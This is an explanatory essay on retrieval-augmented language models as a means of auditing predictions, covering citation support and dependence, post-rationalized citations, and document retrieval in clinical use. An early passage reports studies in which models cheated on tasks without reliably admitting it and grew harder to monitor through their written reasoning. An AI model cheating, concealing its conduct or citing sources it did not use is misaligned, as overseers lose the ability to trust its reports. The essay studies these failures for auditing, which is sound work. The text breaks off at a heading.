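# Retrieval-augmented and evidence-grounded prediction as a way to audit large pre-trained models

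## Why large pre-trained models are hard to audit and what retrieved evidence adds

A retrieval-augmented prediction system searches a set of documents for passages relevant to a question, gives them to a language model along with the question, and returns the model's answer with the passages attached. Someone who has to vouch for the answer, such as a doctor or regulator, can then check it against the passages, which helps because they can't read the model itself in the same way.

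A large pre-trained model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Developers set these numbers by training: they feed the network a huge amount of text with some words hidden, and adjust the weights a little each time it predicts the hidden words poorly. "Pre-trained" means that this happens before anyone adapts the model to a particular job. To predict well, the network has to learn facts as well as grammar. For example, BERT, an early model from Google, fills the blank in "The ___ is the currency of the United Kingdom" with "pound", although nobody entered that fact in a database. *REALM* (Guu, Lee and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to show how much such models absorb.

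Parametric memory is what a model has absorbed into its weights and can state without consulting a document. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) used the term for the weights of their language model, which they contrasted with a "non-parametric memory", an index of Wikipedia passages that the system could search.

Parametric memory has no entries to look up. When a model outputs the word "pound", no line in its file of weights contains that word, and no record identifies the training sentences it was learned from. Guu and colleagues point out that it is difficult to determine what knowledge a network holds, and where. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) adds that updating this knowledge is expensive and tracing its provenance is hard. These problems remain even with open models, whose weights anyone can download and print.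 Anthropic's 2023 post *decomposing language models into understandable components* explains that researchers know the mathematics of a trained network exactly, but still do not understand why those operations produce the behaviour they see.

When an auditor asks a model for its reasons, the model produces a fluent rationale, but it generates that rationale word by word, just as it generated the answer, and nothing in the process forces the two to match. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, studied what models report when they cheat, meaning that they reach a goal by means nobody intended. Every model it tested for this behaviour attempted to cheat. The models did not reliably report the cheating when asked, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. Cheating on a task differs from explaining a medical answer, so the study does not measure how often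 rationales are false, but it shows that a model's account of its own conduct can omit what an auditor most needs to know.

### Two questions an auditor may ask

Someone checking a model's output may want to know whether the prediction is right or why the model made it. These two questions call for different evidence.

Suppose a model reads hospital records and estimates that a patient has a 30% risk of a stroke in the coming year. A cardiologist who doubts the estimate can check it against the patient's record and published guidelines without knowing how the model reached it. A hospital deciding whether to use the model on its next ten thousand patients does need to know how. If the model responded to the name of the clinic instead of the blood pressure readings, its estimate could be right for this patient and badly wrong for patients at another clinic. A prediction can also be wrong even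 when the reason for it is clear, as when a system accurately copies an outdated guideline.

Retrieved evidence helps mostly with the first question, but readers can easily mistake it for an answer to the second. The rest of the subject requires distinguishing support (the passage, read by itself, establishes the claim) from dependence (changing the passage could have changed the output).

Two other approaches address the second question directly. One is to read the model's internals, and work from late 2026 makes this look more feasible than most researchers had assumed. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron, a single computing unit in the network, contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that many neurons lie behind a given fact, but that these generally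 represent concepts related to it. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, wrote short descriptions of neurons in one open model. Using these descriptions, a second model could distinguish text that activates a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The other approach is to read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. This can work because a sufficiently long series of reasoning steps has to pass through the written text at some point, as *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains. But models now need the text less, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. One of AISI's tests, described in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, used mathematics problems with no written working allowed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra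 solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links the trend to better pre-training and expects it to continue. Neither approach gives the reader a source document to check. It is valuable to know from a readable neuron that a concept was active, but a cardiologist cannot check the neuron against a guideline.

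### One question through a retrieval-augmented system

One question Lewis and colleagues asked their system was "what currency needed in scotland". The answer is known, so the question is useful for following how the system works.

Before anyone asks a question, the developers choose a source collection, here a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, and split it into 21 million passages of 100 words each. A neural network called an encoder then turns each passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Texts on related topics should get similar vectors. The developers store the vectors in an index built for fast searching.

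When the question arrives, a second encoder turns it into a vector of the same length, and this vector is the query. The system scores a passage by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. If *x* is the question and *z* a passage, with vectors q(*x*) and d(*z*), the probability that the retriever assigns to the passage is

p(*z* | *x*) ∝ exp( d(*z*) · q(*x*) )

so that a higher score means a larger share of the total. The system keeps only the few passages at the top, five or ten in the training runs. With luck one of them comes from an article on Scotland or on sterling, and names the pound.

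Next the system joins the text of the passage to the text of the question, and the combined text goes into the generator. This was BART, a language model with 400 million parameters. The generator assigns a probability to each possible answer *y*. In one of the two versions that the researchers built, it does this once for every retrieved passage, and the system then takes an average in which highly ranked passages count for more:

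p(*y* | *x*) ≈ Σ p(*z* | *x*) · p(*y* | *x*, *z*), summed over the retrieved passages

The 2020 system output only the answer, "The currency needed in Scotland is the pound sterling." Later systems add citations, each pointing from a sentence in the answer to the passage meant to support it.

| Step | What a person can inspect | What remains neural computation |
|---|---|---|
| Index the sources | The documents, their dates, where the cuts fall | The vector for each passage |
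| Form the query | The wording of the question | The vector for the question |
| Rank the passages | The ordered list and the scores | Why one passage scored above another |
| Place them in the input | The complete text that the generator receives | Nothing |
| Generate the answer | The answer | How far it drew on the passages and how far on parametric memory |
| Cite | The cited passage beside the claim | Why the model picked that passage, where the model writes the citation |

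The middle column is an improvement over a bare model if the operator keeps the logs, because an auditor who arrives six months later needs the passages as they stood when the prediction was made. The right-hand column contains two networks whose workings no one can read directly, the ranking model and the generator, and each can mislead in a different way.

A high rank looks like a judgment that the passage is good evidence. The training of these retrievers rewards something else. Guu and colleagues work out how one training step changes the score of a passage, and the change is proportional to

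r(*z*) = [ p(*y* | *z*, *x*) / p(*y* | *x*) − 1 ] · p(*z* | *x*)

where *y* is now the correct answer. The bracket is positive when the passage makes the correct answer more likely than the retrieved passages do on average. So the retriever learns to find text that helps the generator, whatever the reason it helps. Lewis and colleagues trained in a similar way, without labels for which passage the system ought to fetch, although they started from a retriever that had already learned to find passages containing answers. Often the two aims coincide. On a fact-checking task, the top-ranked passage came from an article that human annotators had marked as evidence in 71% of cases, which also leaves a good many where it did not.

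The generator is harder to audit, as the Scotland question shows. Lewis and colleagues also gave the question to BART alone, with no passages, and it answered "The currency needed in Scotland is Pound sterling," so the fact was already in its parametric memory. When the full system gives the same answer alongside a passage about sterling, a reader can confirm that the answer is right but cannot tell from the passage and answer alone whether the passage influenced it.

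### What the 2020 papers claimed

By 2020, systems could already search for documents and extract answers from them. The two papers added retrieval to the training of large language models, and both presented it partly as a way to make the models less opaque.

Guu and colleagues, at Google, set out to capture knowledge in a "more modular and interpretable way". They argued that each item in their system's memory belongs to a document, whereas other memory networks of the time held unnamed vectors, and that users need to know where an answer came from before they can trust it. Lewis and colleagues, most of them at Facebook, wrote that "accessed knowledge can be inspected and interpreted", and that people can read a memory made of raw text and correct it by editing the index.

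The REALM and RAG papers mostly measured accuracy. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, REALM gave the exact answer 40.4% of the time, compared with 34.5% for a model without retrieval that was about thirty times larger. RAG reached 44.5%. In a test of generated quiz clues, human raters found RAG's clue more factual than BART's in 42.7% of pairs and less factual in 7.1%. These results were strong for the time and are the main reason the method spread. Neither paper reports a trial in which people used the retrieved passages to catch errors.

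The evidence on interpretability consists largely of worked examples. In REALM's best one, the model must predict the word "Fermat" in a sentence saying that an equilateral triangle is easy to construct with straightedge and compass "because 3 is a ___ prime". BERT, which had no retrieval, gave the word a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴. REALM gave it 1.0 when given a passage about 257 being a Fermat prime and the 257-sided polygon being constructible. The average over all eight retrieved passages was 0.129, so the prediction plainly depended on that one passage. Yet the passage, as quoted, doesn't show that 3 is a Fermat prime. The prediction therefore depended on a passage that at most partly supports it, the reverse of what may have happened with the Scottish pound.

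In one example from the RAG paper, the system was asked to write a quiz clue whose answer is "Hemingway", and it named two of his novels. The second version of RAG can reweigh the passages for every token (a word or piece of a word), so the researchers could plot which passage counted most at each point. The passage that mentions *The Sun Also Rises* dominated as the system began that title, but the passage weights flattened out after the title's first token. Lewis and colleagues suspected that the generator no longer depended on the passage, so they gave BART alone the words "The Sun", and it completed the title. They interpret this to mean that the passages guide the generation and draw out knowledge already stored in the model's parameters. This makes it harder to treat a retrieved passage as the source of the words.

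RAG correctly answered 11.8% of the Natural Questions items for which no retrieved passage contained the correct answer. Its developers count this as an advantage over systems that can only copy out a span of text, and it does improve accuracy. Some of these answers may have come from indirect clues in the passages, but others presumably came from parametric memory. In those cases, an auditor sees a correct answer next to text that does not establish it. REALM's designers explicitly allowed for predictions that need no lookup by adding an empty "null document" to the retrieved set, which the system could assign weight to instead. They also warned that if early retrievals are poor, the network learns to ignore retrieved documents altogether.

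The best evidence that answers do depend on the retrieved text comes from swapping indexes. Lewis and colleagues listed 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked the same system who held each one, using a Wikipedia index from each date in turn. When the index matched the date in the question, the system was right about 70% of the time for 2016 and 68% for 2018. It named only 12% of the 2016 office holders with the 2018 index, and only 4% of the 2018 office holders with the 2016 index. The weights were the same, so the index must have driven most of the correct answers. This shows that the system as a whole depended on its index for questions chosen because the facts had changed, but an auditor cannot tell from this result whether a particular answer came from the index.

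Later systems took the idea further. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* describes RETRO, which matched larger models by drawing on a very large external store of text, and then Atlas, whose store developers can update without changing the generator. Igbekele and Daramola (2026) write in *Characterising and Analysing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Techniques* that organisations increasingly build products on retrieval, though they counted papers rather than deployments. Their database search returned 364 papers, and 110 remained after they removed duplicates and irrelevant results.

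One common design they list simply retrieves documents and feeds them to the generator. In practice, this usually means pasting all the passages into a single input for a general-purpose language model. This is simpler than the 2020 method and works with models that the developer cannot retrain. But it removes the sum over passages, and with it the per-passage weights that Lewis and colleagues used to see where the Hemingway passage stopped mattering.

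## Deciding what the link to evidence must show

Before building a system that cites evidence, designers have to decide what readers should be able to conclude from a citation. They can require several properties, and a system can have one without the others.

Suppose a hospital's system claims that a patient has atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm that can lead to strokes), that she is 78, that she has never had a serious bleed, and that guidelines recommend a blood thinner for patients like her. It cites a cardiology note for the heart rhythm, the admission record for her age, and a national guideline for the recommendation.

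Coverage is the share of claims that have a citation, here three out of four, whether or not the cited sources support them. Support is missing if, for example, the cardiology note cited for the claim about her heart reads "possible atrial fibrillation, monitor ordered", which does not establish the claim. Dependence is missing if the system recommends blood thinners to every 78-year-old regardless of heart rhythm, because changing the cardiology note would not change the recommendation.

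The remaining two properties concern the documents. Completeness of evidence means that the retrieved passages include everything relevant in the source collection, including evidence against the prediction. An old discharge letter recording a stomach bleed would be a reason for caution about the blood thinner. If the search missed that letter, the recommendation could be dangerous even if every citation were sound. Source quality is whether a passage should be believed, which is doubtful if, for example, the guideline is ten years out of date.

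| Property | What it establishes | Which of the auditor's questions it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | How much of the answer a reader can look up | Neither, until someone checks the citations |
| Support | The claim follows from the passage | Is the prediction right? (if the passage is) |
| Dependence | The passage could have changed the output | Why did the model make it? |
| Completeness of evidence | The search missed nothing relevant in the collection | Is the prediction right? |
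| Source quality | The passage is accurate and current | Is the prediction right? |

Only dependence addresses why the model made a prediction. An auditor can check the other properties by reading documents, but checking dependence requires rerunning the model with something changed or looking inside the model.

Coverage is the easiest to measure and to inflate. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) discuss an answer about how long Gabby, a character in *The Choice*, is in a coma. The answer has two citations on the word "novel" and three on the book's title, but none on "three months", which is what the user asked for. So coverage has to be counted by claim, and someone has to decide which claims matter. Wallat and colleagues also object to maximising coverage. If a model produced a statement from parametric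 memory, they would rather it omit the citation, or name "model memory" as the source, than cite a passage it didn't use.

### The "according to" test for support

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, gave support a formal definition, which they call "attributable to identified sources" or AIS. Let *s* be a sentence, *t* the time at which someone interprets it, and *P* one or more parts of a collection, such as paragraphs from Wikipedia. The system has to supply *P* along with *s*. The sentence is then attributable to *P* if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence,

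"According to *P*, *s*."

For this to work, the sentence has to make sense on its own. In one of their examples, a user asks about George Harrison's first solo album and then how old he was when it came out, and the system replies "he was 25 years old". To test that reply against a source, the person checking has to know who "he" is and when he was 25, so they first expand it to "George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* was released". The time *t* matters for sentences such as "George Harrison died over 15 years ago", which was true in 2021 but not in 2010.

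The Wikipedia paragraph in the example gives Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the album's release date, November 1968, but not his age when the album came out. The reader has to subtract the years, notice that his birthday had already passed, and take "his debut solo album" to mean Harrison's. Rashkin and colleagues accept this kind of reasoning but list it among the cases that are difficult to judge. Another is a claim that the *Lord of the Rings* films last 558 minutes in total, based on a passage that gives three running times (178, 179 and 201). Besides adding the times, the reader must know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all the times refer to the theatrical editions.

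The designer therefore has to decide how much a reader may add to the passage. A generic hearer is probably the wrong judge of whether a guideline covers "patients like her", because most people lack the clinical knowledge needed to tell.

The test does not consider whether the source is true, because Rashkin and colleagues treat source quality as a separate measurement. A claim copied accurately from an obsolete guideline therefore passes. The test also does not consider how the system arrived at the sentence, so a system could write *s* from parametric memory, search for a paragraph that supports it, and still pass.

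### A faithful citation and its double

Wallat and colleagues wanted a definition that would exclude this last case. Take a statement *s* that expresses a claim *c*, and a document *a*. They call the pair (*s*, *a*) a faithful citation if:

- *a* is among the documents that the model retrieved as context,
- *a* supports *c*, and
- *a* causally affected *c*.

Citation faithfulness therefore means both support and dependence, for a document the model had in its input. The definition refers to the claim as well as the statement because systems often attach citations to fragments. If a model cites a document for the word "tallest" in an answer about penguins, the document has to support the claim that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world.

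The main example from Wallat and colleagues is the question "What is the capital of Germany?" The system retrieves two documents, one stating that the capital is Berlin and the other that Berlin has the best night-life. The model answers that the capital is Berlin and cites the first document. The citation is faithful if the model took the answer from that document. But the model may have already learned the answer in training and cited the document because it agreed. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) describes the same sequence, in which the model writes an answer it learned in training, then scans the passages and cites the one that fits.

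The two outputs are identical, and document 1 supports the answer in both cases, so both pass a support check. Post-rationalization is harder to detect when the model is better at matching passages to the answer it already had. A model that does this poorly may cite document 2 just because it contains the word "Berlin", and a support check would catch the error because document 2 doesn't establish what the capital is.

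The reverse also occurs. A model might use a document stating that Bonn is no longer the capital to answer "Berlin", and cite that document. The answer depends on the document, but the document doesn't name Berlin. REALM's prediction about the Fermat prime was a case of this kind.

The output alone doesn't show whether a cited document influenced the answer, so Wallat and colleagues propose two conditions that every faithful citation should meet. First, if someone changes the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either produce a different statement or get the same one from another source, such as a second document or its own memory. Second, adding irrelevant documents to the input should not change the citations, as long as the answer stays the same.

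Both conditions are necessary for a citation to be faithful, but they are not sufficient. The first is also hard to apply. Suppose an auditor changes "Berlin" to "Bonn" in document 1 and the model still answers "Berlin". The model may have ignored the document both times. It may also have used the original document, then rejected the altered one as implausible and fallen back on memory, and the condition allows this second case. Wallat and colleagues think that separating the two cases requires a better understanding of the model's internals, and their experiment tests the second condition instead. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) altered the evidence by planting a false value in every retrieved passage that contained the true one. They traced 1.2% to 15.7% of citable claims to memory, depending on the model.

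Other researchers have taken up the definition. *Advancing ESG Intelligence* (2026), which presents a benchmark for sustainable finance, uses it under the headings existence, support and causality, and *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls the faithfulness of citations a "critical, unverified assumption". But papers still use the terms differently. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) uses "faithfulness gap" only for a lack of support, where an answer's citations don't back up its claims. *ProvenAI* (2026) scores "citation fidelity" by comparing the titles of the cited documents with a list of the right ones, so a system can score well even if it cites the right document for the wrong claim. The paper measures dependence separately, as "resource influence", by removing a document and checking whether the answer or its citations change. A buyer who reads that a product is "95% faithful"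 can't interpret the figure without knowing which of these the vendor measured.

### Four positions on what is enough

Researchers disagree about which properties a justification needs, partly because they have different uses in mind.

Much of the attribution literature treats a checkable justification as enough. Rashkin and colleagues want systems to give "sufficient and concise evidence" for their claims, so that users can see how far the sources support those claims. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) defends a stronger version of this view for AI advice in general. It argues that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the recommendation, and that the explanation's faithfulness to the model's process is "largely irrelevant". Fok and Weld point out that people often reach an answer quickly and work out a justification afterwards,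 and that the justification can still be good.

Fok and Weld's evidence is a table of 29 experiments in which people made decisions with the help of an AI system and its explanations. In five of these, the explanation allowed people to verify the answer, and in all five the person and the system together did better than either alone. None of the other 24 showed a clear gain of this kind. However, Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and did so after the results had been published.

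Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. They hold that an explanation must be faithful if it is presented as an account of what the model did. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation describes how the model reached its prediction. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge acts on it with legal consequences.

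On this view, asking people whether an explanation seems right cannot test its faithfulness, because if they understood the model well enough to judge, they wouldn't need the explanation. Showing that an explanation improves users' decisions doesn't prove it faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlighting would be useful, since users would make better decisions with it, but it would reveal nothing about the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation can be perfectly faithful, and they ask for degrees of faithfulness instead of a yes or no. Wallat and colleagues apply the same standard to citations, which they regard as the model's explanation of where its information came from. They argue that if this explanation is false, the trust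 it creates is misplaced.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, recommends making high-stakes decisions with models that let people see how the inputs determine the output, instead of trying to explain opaque ones. Rudin argues that if a separate explanation matched the original model perfectly, nobody would need the original. So the explanation must be wrong somewhere, and the user doesn't know where. Even an explanation that always predicts the same output can misdescribe the model. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so a second model could reproduce many of the predictions with a rule about race, and a defendant would hear that race was the reason when the original model never used it.

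Rudin also thinks that simple models lose less accuracy than people assume. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict rearrest, takes more than 130 inputs. Rudin reports that a model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, is equally accurate. Having more inputs also makes data-entry errors more likely. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). A judge can also see at once what a three-rule model leaves out, but many judges may not know that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime.

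This evidence is strongest for data that comes in tables with meaningful columns, such as ages and counts. It is much weaker for free text, which retrieval systems mostly handle. Designers can still move towards Rudin's ideal by scoring each piece of evidence separately and adding up the scores. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that someone has to verify. Researchers regarded attention weights, which show how strongly a network draws on each part of its input, as inherently interpretable until later experiments cast doubt on this.

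Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, share Rudin's distrust of explanations added afterwards, but respond differently, by relying on testing for decisions about individual patients. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, quotes their demand for "thorough and rigorous validation" across many distinct populations, with evidence that patients do better and that marginalised groups are not harmed. The problem with explanations is what they call the interpretability gap. A heat map of a lung scan shows which region influenced the model but not which feature of that region did, and doctors tend to assume it was whatever they would have looked for themselves.

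Supporters of validation compare AI systems with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully understand why lithium stabilises mood, but trials justified using both. *The Allure of Simplicity* calls this position reliabilism and describes it as an argument that medicine should, for consistency, hold machine learning to the same standards of evidence as its other interventions. On this view, rejecting a more accurate model because nobody can explain it also harms the patients whose disease it would have caught.

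Holm accepts that validation may sometimes be enough, but not where doctor and patient decide together. If a system ranks treatments for breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts, the patient will want to know why this should work better than the alternatives, and telling her that the system is very accurate does not answer her question. Holm concludes that such decisions require an explanation of the output. However, much of what she needs to know is about the treatments, not the network. A trial that compared them in women like her would help, and a retrieval system could cite it, whether or not the trial influenced the ranking.

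### How far a checkable justification goes

When a reader can check a claim completely, the cause of the output doesn't affect whether the claim is justified. Someone who reads in a reliable, current reference work that Berlin is the capital of Germany has good grounds to believe it, and a post-rationalized citation leads them to the same page as a faithful one. Fok and Weld compare this to a maze. If a system draws a path through the maze, the user can trace it to confirm that it works, regardless of how the system found it.

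A complete check requires more than supporting evidence, though. Fok and Weld limit their argument about factual questions to trusted sources. If other evidence could overturn the claim, the reader also needs some assurance that the evidence is complete, as in the example of the missing discharge letter. The check also works only if the reader carries it out and the evidence can settle the claim.

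Most auditors can check only a sample. Suppose an auditor draws 300 claims at random from last year's answers and finds that the cited passages support all of them. If 1% of all claims lacked support, a clean sample of this size would occur only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the true rate is probably below 1%. The auditor can conclude this without knowing what caused the answers, as long as the unchecked claims come from the same pool. The conclusion may not hold once the pool changes. If the guideline committee halves a recommended dose and the hospital updates its index, a system that depends on its passages will give the new dose, but one that answers from memory will repeat the old dose and may well cite the new guideline for it. The auditor couldn't have distinguished the two systems using last year's sample, because the remembered dose still matched the guideline.

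If nobody opens the cited source, the presence of a citation doesn't help in judging the claim either. In the larger models that Abbas and colleagues tested, claims from memory carried citations about as often as claims from the passages. Yet *Verified Misguidance* (2026) cites earlier research in which people found answers with more citations more credible, whether or not the sources supported them.

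Judgments and probabilities are harder to check than facts. No passage in a patient's record entails that her risk of a stroke in the next year is 30%. Her age and blood pressure would be just as consistent with an estimate of 15% or 45%, and whether she has a stroke that year won't settle which estimate was right. The reader can verify the facts that the system cites, but not the step from those facts to the estimate. To check that step, a hospital can compare estimates with outcomes over many patients, as Ghassemi and colleagues would want. About thirty of every hundred patients with an estimate of 30% should have a stroke. The hospital can also find out how much each fact changed the estimate, which is a question about dependence.

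Knowing what caused a judgment still doesn't guarantee that the judgment is right. Fok and Weld describe a film review that opens by praising the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. A model labels it positive and highlights the praise. Those words may have produced the label, but the label is wrong, and the reader would need the end of the review to see that. Fok and Weld make a similar point about a system that has to pick which of a maze's three exits has the shortest route. Drawing only the route to the chosen exit hardly helps, because the user can't compare it with anything. They predict that drawing the shortest route to each exit would help, though they didn't test this. The equivalent for a system that cites evidence is to retrieve passages for the alternatives as well as for the prediction. For judgments, then, whether the evidence is complete may matter to the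 reader as much as whether the prediction depends on it.

An auditor who wants to predict the model's next error needs to know whether its predictions depend on the evidence it cites. Fok and Weld restrict their argument to single decisions and accept that faithful explanations may be useful for debugging a model or judging how well it will generalise. If a model that looks for lung cancer bases its diagnosis on a mark outside the lung, a doctor has reason to worry about the next scan even if this diagnosis is correct. A citation can hide the same kind of fault. The stroke model that responds to the name of the clinic could cite accurate blood pressure readings for every patient, and each citation would pass a support check. An auditor could find the fault by changing only the clinic's name in a record and running the model again.

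## Choosing the sources and retrieving the right passages

A citation can only point to a passage that the search returned. In the example of the 78-year-old with atrial fibrillation, the old discharge letter recording a stomach bleed might never reach the model. Perhaps nobody loaded the letter into the system, the software split it at a bad point, or the search ranked it eleventh when the model reads only ten passages. Designers influence all of these steps before anyone asks a question.

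### Which documents to admit, and in which version

A hospital that limits retrieval to its own guidelines and the patient's record knows where every document came from, but many questions can't be answered from those documents. More questions can be answered from the open web, but anyone can add to it. Even an authoritative source can be unsuitable for a particular question. PubMed, the main database of biomedical abstracts, is a sensible place to check a claim about a drug trial but a poor one for a claim about a local vaccination campaign.

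Each document also needs a date, a version and a status (current, superseded or retracted), stored separately from the text so that the search can filter on them. The text rarely contains this information. Nothing in a 2016 guideline shows that a new one replaced it in 2024, and the text of a retracted paper may be unchanged, even though journals usually retract papers for serious error or misconduct.

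Language models are bad at recognizing retracted papers. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted articles, and the models classed 82% to 88% of them as not retracted. Their training data may be part of the reason. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) searched a large research corpus for 18,553 retracted health and biology papers and estimates that it contains about 48% of them. In 79% of the sampled cases, nothing in the corpus mentioned the retraction. Looking up a paper's status works much better. OpenAlex, a public index of research, flagged 392 of 397 retracted papers. But research tools don't always check. In a 2025 test republished on the blog beSpacific, MIT Technology Review asked several tools questions based on 21 retracted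 papers. Elicit referenced five, Perplexity 11 and Ai2 ScholarQA 17.

Old versions should stay in the archive for later audits, but the search should skip them for today's patients. Dates matter within a patient's record too. A program that compares only wording can barely distinguish a potassium reading from March from one taken yesterday, so the system also has to use the date.

### Cutting documents into passages

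Encoders accept only a limited length of text, and a single vector for a 40-page guideline would blur its topics together. In *When Cases Get Rare* (2026), a benchmark of clinical questions that fall outside the guidelines, one retriever's top ten results contained 66.0% of the relevant documents (Recall@10) when the system cut off every document and query after 512 tokens. This rose to 87.5% when the system split the text into pieces instead.

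The best place to cut documents into passages is less clear. *A Systematic Investigation of Document Chunking Strategies and Embedding Sensitivity* (Shaukat, Adnan and Kuhn, 2026) compared 36 methods across six subjects. Groups of two paragraphs did best, averaging about 0.459 on nDCG@5, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards putting the most relevant passages first. Cutting every 100 characters scored below 0.244, but this is a weak baseline, because 100 characters is little more than a line of print and can't hold much evidence. In health texts, passages of varying length did best, so a hospital should test the options on its own documents. *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering* (Bennani, 2026) found no measurable benefit from letting neighbouring passages overlap, and answers got worse once the model received more than about 2,500 tokens of context.

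Where a document is split into passages also matters to the auditor, who will check the retrieved passage. Suppose a guideline recommends a blood thinner in one paragraph and lists the exceptions in the next. A passage that ends between the two supports a recommendation that the full page would not. *Pursuing Best Industrial Practices for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Medical Domain* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to search on small passages but return the longer passage around each match.

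### Three ways to rank passages

The oldest method still in wide use counts how often the words of the query appear in a passage. Its standard formula, BM25, gives more weight to rare words and corrects for passage length. It is fast, it handles drug names and code numbers well, and anyone can see why a passage scored highly. But a search for "stomach bleed" may miss a letter that says "upper GI haemorrhage".

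Learned similarity, the vector method that Lewis and colleagues used, can match those two phrases. But it has a limit that better training can't remove, as Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved. Suppose a collection has *n* documents and a search returns *k* of them. Suppose also that every possible set of *k* documents should be the result of some query, with a gap of at least 2γ between the scores of the documents in the set and the rest. The vectors then need at least

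d ≥ log C(*n*, *k*) / log(1 + 1/γ)

entries, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of possible sets. The reason is geometric: each set needs its own query vector, these vectors have to lie a minimum distance apart, and a space of *d* dimensions has room for only so many of them. With a million documents, results of 1,000 documents and a gap of 0.2, *d* has to be at least 3,296. Most web-scale systems use fewer than 1,000 entries, and the largest research models use about 4,096.

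No hospital needs every possible set, so the theorem doesn't show that any particular search will fail. Weller and colleagues also built a test with 50,000 short documents about what people like and 1,000 queries such as "who likes apples?", each with two correct documents. Leading embedding models (encoders that produce one vector per text) struggled to get even 20% of the correct documents into their top 100, while BM25 was almost perfect. When the researchers replaced the liked items with synonyms in a smaller version with 46 documents, BM25's score fell by more than 89%, compared with 38.9% for one of the embedding models. Vectors with 12 entries are in principle enough for the smaller version, but the embedding models failed on it even before the change to synonyms, so the theorem explains only part of their poor performance.

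A language model can instead read the question and the documents together. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, given all 46 documents and all 1,000 queries at once, answered every query correctly. Reading a whole collection is slow and expensive, so designers may give the model only the top candidates from a faster search, or have it choose which documents to open from short summaries. The faster search may miss the discharge letter, and the model may not open the letter if its summary, such as "admitted with pneumonia, recovered well", leaves out the bleed.

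Many systems combine these methods. Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues note in *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor* (2026) that vector search often needs this combination to be as robust as BM25. In a 2020 competition to search the COVID-19 literature, a basic system from the 1960s won the first round. Modern methods were clearly ahead by the third round, when teams had data to tune them.

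### Why missed records are hard to audit

Someone reading a cited answer sees the passages it cites, but not the ones the search missed. Roberts and colleagues separate precision errors, where the output contains something the patient's data doesn't support, from recall errors, where it omits something important that the data contains. Hallucination is a precision error, and readers can catch it by following the link to the source, although many don't. The tool was supposed to save readers from going through the whole record, but doing so is the only complete check for recall errors.

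Roberts and colleagues conclude that recall errors, more than hallucination, will increasingly limit clinical tools. This is partly a forecast. They expect precision errors to become rarer first because language models have improved much faster than the core search methods. They are persuasive about which errors will go unnoticed, but nobody knows how much harm these errors do. They know of no large study, and say one would be difficult because recall is so hard to measure. They also accept that models able to read longer inputs will miss less, although patient records are growing too. In an ongoing interview study, all eight clinicians raised hallucination as a concern, but none had thought seriously about omissions until the interviewer asked.

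Small error rates add up when a prediction needs several records. Suppose the recommendation for the 78-year-old needs the cardiology note, a kidney test and the discharge letter, and the search finds each with an independent probability of 0.9. The probability of finding all three is then 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. For ten records, it would be 0.35. To find all three with probability 0.9, the search must find each one with probability of about 0.965. Real misses are unlikely to be independent. At the original rate of 0.9 per record, the probability of finding all three can be as high as 0.90 if misses cluster in the same patients, such as those with badly scanned files. It is 0.70 if no patient has more than one miss.

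### When the passages are insufficient or merely related

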